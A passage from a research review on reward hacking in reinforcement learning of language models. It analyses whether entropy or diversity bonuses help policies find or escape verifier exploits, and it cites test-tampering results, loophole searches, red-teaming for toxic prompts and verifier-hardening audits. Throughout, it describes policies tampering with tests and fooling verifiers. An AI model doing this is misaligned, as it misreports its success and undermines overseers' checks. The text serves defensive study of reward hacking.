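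Models of every size locked into both exploits. In Boat Race, the two larger models earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero, compared with roughly 50 for completing laps. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model earned about 40 observed and 25 hidden. Two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs earned about 25 observed and 10 hidden, and the third stalled. Çağatan and Zhao write that the gap narrows at 14 billion parameters, but by these figures it is about 15 points at both sizes.

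They also conclude that training fails to improve the hidden reward, but their baseline contradicts this. Before training, the models' hidden rewards were between −50 and −63 in Absent Supervisor and between −23 and −29 in Boat Race. Training raised the hidden reward considerably, but it raised the observed reward more, and the policy still fell well short of the intended behaviour.

Çağatan and Zhao then tried to make the policy explore in Absent Supervisor by telling it to consider unexplored regions and question the obvious move. It explored more at first, but settled on the same exploit once it found the shortcut. Showing it ten previous moves instead of two didn't help, and neither did an algorithm that gives credit for individual moves.

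An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 left the exploits in both tasks unchanged. At 0.1, the policy wrote incoherent text and its reward fluctuated at large negative values. The paper shows no curves for these runs and doesn't give their model sizes or number of seeds, so they are weaker evidence than the main results. Still, they are consistent with other work, in which only a narrow range of coefficients is usable. Long episodes may narrow that range further. In *TRE* (2026), coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 helped when mathematics answers were limited to 512 tokens, but cancelled the benefit of allowing longer answers.

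### Why the gridworlds don't settle the escape hypothesis

Token entropy adds variation one choice at a time, but a policy may need a sustained change of plan to escape an exploit. Suppose that change takes eight unusual moves in a row, and the policy makes each with a probability of 10%. The probability of making all eight is one in 100 million. If an entropy bonus doubles the probability of each move, the full sequence becomes 256 times as likely, but its probability is still only about one in 390,000.

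A bonus on whole answers would reward the complete detour, but only after the policy had sampled one, so it would face the same difficulty at the start. It would help afterwards, when a single unusual attempt in a group could get a large positive advantage. None of the gridworld runs used such a bonus.

A more basic problem with calling these results a failure of exploration, as Çağatan and Zhao do, is that even after a policy finds the intended behaviour, training will favour it only if it earns more reward than the exploit. Before the training experiments, they tested a much larger model that completed laps in Boat Race. Its observed reward was 24, barely above the 22 that the trained policies got from the exploit. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut gives more reward than the safe route whenever the supervisor is away. Even perfect exploration would therefore do little to change the policy's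 behaviour in Boat Race, and in Absent Supervisor it would favour the exploit.

Island Navigation, a third task, is a better test because its observed and hidden rewards are the same. The smaller policies learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode and avoids further penalties for each move. Reaching the goal earns about 45, far more than drowning, yet only one of three runs with the 14-billion-parameter model found it. The 0.01 entropy coefficient didn't help here either, which counts against token entropy as a way to escape a poor strategy, since a much better one was available.

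### Countdown-Code and the starting rate of exploits

The discovery hypothesis matters most when the policy rarely produces an exploit at the start. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined how much that starting rate matters. Their policy receives an arithmetic puzzle as a program, together with the test that checks it, and can edit both. An exact check against the original puzzle shows whether the answer is correct, but the training reward does not include this check.

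After reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models had learned to tamper with the program or its test, and the other six had become better at the puzzles. In a further experiment, models were fine-tuned on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. All these solutions had passed the test, but about 1.2% had done so by tampering. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, exploited the test in more than 96% of their answers in the final evaluation, while a Llama model with 8 billion parameters stayed near zero.

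A second experiment varied the share of exploits in a fixed set of 2,000 examples. In all three models, each with about 3 billion parameters, exploitation rose most slowly when 5% of the examples were exploits. In one model, it eventually reached about 80% at every share tested. In the other two, it levelled off at 19% and 40% when the share was 5%, and at 45–52% when the share was 10% or 20%.

Removing the tampered solutions from the fine-tuning data was the most effective fix. The 7-billion-parameter model then hardly exploited the test throughout reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles. A penalty for detected tampering also reduced exploitation and let correctness recover. A strict instruction not to modify the test reduced exploitation too, but correctness fell to zero.

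These results support the discovery hypothesis indirectly. Making an exploit more common at the start led to earlier and often heavier exploitation, so a bonus that made it more common might have the same effect. But the fine-tuning examples taught one complete, working exploit, whereas a diversity bonus favours any unusual answer, and most unusual answers don't pass the test. A more informative experiment would add a diversity bonus to the reward for the six models that never learned to exploit the test on their own.

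Khalifa and colleagues varied the sampling temperature only after training. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter policy exploited the test in 96.3% of answers at temperature 0 and 85.0% at temperature 1. A 3-billion-parameter policy that had learned to exploit the test without fine-tuning did so in 60.7% and 60.0% of answers, respectively. The researchers interpret the first policy's larger drop as a sign that fine-tuning had concentrated its probability on one stereotyped response.

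Each policy used almost exclusively its own kind of exploit at both temperatures, so extra randomness didn't shift either one to a different kind. The 7-billion-parameter policy produced fewer exploits at temperature 1, but the paper doesn't report whether correct solutions or failed attempts replaced them. Sampling at a higher temperature from a policy that has already learned an exploit seems to do little to remove it, but this experiment can't show what a higher temperature would do during training.

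### Temperature during a search for loopholes

One experiment changed the temperature during training. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built simulated institutions from 32 real regulations, each with loopholes that people had used and regulators had later closed. A 30-billion-parameter policy proposes strategies, and a simulator scores them. Whenever the policy exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule against it, and later strategies that break the rule earn no reward.

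The policy found 61% of the known loopholes. The same number of samples from the untrained model found 54%, so most of the loopholes could be found without training. In three of the environments, lowering the training temperature to 0.3 reduced the share found from 70% to 57%. An entropy term, a penalty for diverging from the reference model and periodic resets of the trained weights made little difference.

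The temperature result is the closest thing to direct evidence for the discovery hypothesis, since a policy that sampled more narrowly found fewer exploits. But the effect is small. If all three environments have ten known loopholes, as the one the paper describes in detail does, the policy found 17 of the 30 instead of 21. The added rules also force the policy to keep looking for new exploits. In ordinary training, nobody blocks the first exploit, so the policy can keep earning reward from it.

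### Rewarding novelty when failures are the goal

Novelty rewards have a more natural use in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its failures before someone else does. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues trained one language model to write prompts that led another to produce toxic text. Ordinary reinforcement learning tended to settle on a few prompts that worked, so the researchers added an entropy bonus and rewards for prompts that differed from earlier ones in wording and meaning. The resulting prompts covered more kinds of failure and were at least as effective.

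Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI developed this approach in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They first generated a varied list of attack goals, then trained a model to pursue each goal in ways that differed from its earlier attempts. A separate reward for each goal helps keep the model on that goal, so it can't earn the novelty reward just by writing something strange.

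The same kind of search can target verifiers. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed three deliberately faulty verifiers, running them on many altered inputs to expose their mistakes, and then repaired them step by step.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted before repair | After all repairs | Most effective repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83% | 0% | Require a marked final answer |
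| Tool requests | 87% | 0% | Check the values in the request |
| Code | 56% | 0% | Ignore printed text and check returned values |

One further round altered the answers that had already fooled the faulty verifiers, and every altered answer fooled them again. These percentages describe answers that Ray designed to expose known faults, so they don't estimate how often a policy would fool the verifiers. The zeros cover only the cases the fuzzer generated.

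Ray also tested two existing mathematics verifiers. One accepted 10 of 60 answers that were wrong by Ray's strict standard, and the other accepted none. Both accepted all 40 correct answers, so the second verifier's lower acceptance rate, which Ray presents as a drawback of strictness, came entirely from the ten wrong answers that only the first accepted. The stricter verifier's real drawback was that it couldn't parse 24 of the 100 answers, compared with 10 for the other.

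Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, audited 1,860 tasks in which a model operates a computer. They asked three models to pass the verifier without doing the task, and at least one attempt succeeded on 409 tasks (22%). Some tasks had several unrelated exploits, so fixing one would have left the others open.

Their hardening method first moves the verifier into a separate environment that the model can't modify. One model then searches for exploits and another repairs the verifier. After each accepted repair, the next search targets the repaired verifier. The repaired verifier has to accept known legitimate solutions and a new one from a model that hasn't seen the verifier. The table shows results, as percentages of individual attempts, for Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the ones that did the hardening.

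| Tasks | Attacks without the verifier's code | Attacks with the verifier's code | Legitimate attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | 69.9 → 12.1 | 99.3 → 63.1 | 93.1 → 91.2 |
| KernelBench | 93.1 → 0.0 | 98.1 → 81.1 | 98.7 → 98.1 |
| SETA | 90.1 → 35.1 | 98.9 → 74.2 | 95.3 → 90.3 |

Searching for new attacks after each repair protected the verifier better than a single repair did. On Terminal Bench, 83.3% of attacks made with access to the verifier's code still succeeded after a single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks, compared with 63.1% after repeated search and repair. The paper's discussion gives a lower figure for the single repair, 72.5%, but that version skipped the checks on legitimate solutions and accepted fewer of them.

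Switching to a different kind of verifier sometimes works better than repeatedly repairing the existing one. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) compared two verifiers on 450 hand-labelled attempts at assistant tasks. Only 53% of the attempts that a language-model judge accepted were correct, compared with 99% for a verifier that checked every change the assistant made against a reference. Together with the paper's other accuracy figures, this implies that the judge accepted about a third of wrong attempts and the reference-based verifier fewer than 1%.

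### How far this carries over to ordinary training

The discovery hypothesis is plausible because red-teaming shows that a novelty reward can widen the set of failures a policy finds, and the audit shows that many verifiers can fail in more than one way. But red-teaming rewards only failures, so the novelty reward always spreads the search among failures. In ordinary training, the verifier also accepts genuine solutions, and a diversity bonus may spread the policy over those instead.

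Zeng and colleagues also told their models to look for exploits and, in the hardest tests, gave them the verifier's code. An ordinary policy has neither advantage, so their 22% is the share of tasks that can be exploited, not the share a policy would exploit during training. Fuzzing has a similar limitation, because it measures a verifier's false positives but not how likely a policy is to produce them.

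Repairs also change the incentives. The hardening loop and the loophole experiment both block an exploit after finding it, so the next success has to be different. This works like a novelty bonus large enough to cancel the whole reward for repetition. An ordinary bonus is much smaller, so an exploit can keep earning the task reward after it stops looking novel.

These methods are more clearly useful before training than for predicting what happens during it. A developer can find verifier errors with a novelty-seeking attacker, fix them, and then train a separate policy. It is still unknown whether the repaired verifiers reduce hacking in that later training, because Ray trained no language model and Zeng and colleagues leave the question to future work.

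### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary the strength of a diversity bonus against a verifier with known errors. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* does acknowledge that an added reward could increase reward hacking, and *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) lists as an open question how to encourage exploration without verifiable rewards while limiting reward hacking.

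In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) provide a useful model for the verifier side of the experiment. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication questions, each with 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. The verifier always accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer per question, and the researchers varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer.

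Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13% of the answers the verifier accepted. With GRPO in groups of eight, this share fell by 10 percentage points when the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each question, and rose by 66 points when it accepted the same one for every question. The model uses the same parameters for all the questions, so when the verifier rejects an answer to one question, that answer becomes less likely on the others too. An experiment on diversity bonuses therefore has to control how many prompts each exploit works on, as well as how many errors the verifier makes.

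The same paper uses a baseline that also appears in Gai and colleagues' analysis: with a penalty of strength κ for leaving the reference model and no bonus, accepted answers keep their original proportions. A gated bonus changes this. If an exploit has a fixed diversity score b_H and a genuine solution has b_G, the odds of the exploit against the genuine solution change by a factor of

exp(λ(b_H − b_G)/κ).

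With λ = 0.1, κ = 0.05 and an exploit that scores 0.5 higher, the factor is 2.7, so if the exploit made up 10% of accepted answers before, it would make up 23% after. GRPO's normalisation and a score that changes with the policy would alter this result, and the experiment could measure by how much.

A full version of the experiment could use these settings.

| Part of the experiment | Settings |
|---|---|
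| Task | Puzzles with an exact check of correctness that never affects training |
| Verifier error | One exploit, accepted on a fixed 0%, 10%, 30% or 60% of prompts |
| Bonus | None; token entropy; dissimilarity within the group, gated and ungated; gated surprise under a frozen model; gated random scores |
| Strength | Three weights or coefficients for each bonus |
| Starting policy | Exploit in 1% of answers, or in most answers |
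| Repeats | Ten seeds for each combination |

The random scores control for the updates that any uneven bonus produces when the verifier accepts every response in a group. If random scores hasten exploitation as much as dissimilarity scores do, the cause is normalisation rather than the search for novelty. In the runs where the verifier never accepts the exploit, a rise in the exploit's frequency would come from the bonus alone.

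A starting rate of 1% would make the test sensitive. With 256 answers per step, the verifier would at first reward between 0.3 and 1.5 exploits per step, slightly below the level at which exploitation began in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. Most runs without a bonus should stay free of exploitation, and a bonus that made the exploit somewhat more common could cause exploitation to begin. A short pilot would have to confirm this for the chosen model and puzzles.

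The hidden check needs its own set of test prompts. Moya and colleagues kept their training, calibration and test tasks separate, so that no combination of rules and input appeared in more than one set. For preference rewards, where no exact check exists, a panel of stronger judges could replace the hidden check. Mahmoud and colleagues chose their training judges by their rate of agreement with such a panel, which was 76–82% for the weak judge and 92% for the strong one. Judges with agreement rates between those levels would provide a range of error rates.

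The main outcomes would be the step at which exploitation begins and the exploit's final share of accepted answers. Onset could be defined by Lyu and colleagues' rule, a five-point rise at two consecutive checks. Runs in which exploitation never begins should stay in the analysis as "no onset by the last step", because dropping them could hide the effect of a bonus that prevents exploitation.

Researchers should also compare policies at the same task reward, because a bonus may slow all learning, which would delay exploitation without making the policy safer. At a task reward of 0.7, one policy might give correct answers 65% of the time and exploit the verifier 5% of the time, while another is correct 40% of the time and exploits the verifier 30% of the time. Li, Pandey and Chen found a similar gap when they compared two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors. At one learning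 rate, correctness differed by 38 points on average, although the verifier's reward stayed at 0.973 or above with both.

Ten seeds is a reasonable number because results can vary widely between seeds. In one of their conditions, wrong answers made up from 2% to 56% of accepted answers at the end of training, depending only on the seed. When every question shared the same wrong answer, tripling the learning rate increased the average rise in that answer's share from 3 to 60 percentage points. The main comparisons should therefore use at least two learning rates and run GRPO with and without division by the standard deviation.

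The settings in the table add up to 1,280 runs, even at a single learning rate. A first stage could compare no bonus, gated dissimilarity at two weights and gated random scores at the same two weights, with the exploit accepted on 0% or 30% of prompts. This would take 100 runs if all of them started from the policy that rarely exploits. If exploitation began earlier with dissimilarity than with random scores, that would support the discovery hypothesis.

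Testing the escape hypothesis requires a policy that already exploits the verifier in most of its answers. Genuine solutions should still appear in a few percent of answers and pass more often than the exploit, so that the policy can earn more reward by abandoning the exploit, which it can't do in Boat Race or Absent Supervisor. If the exploit's share then fell faster with the bonus than without it, and correctness rose at the same time, exploration would have helped the policy escape. If the share fell but correctness stayed flat, the policy would only have replaced the exploit with other wrong answers.
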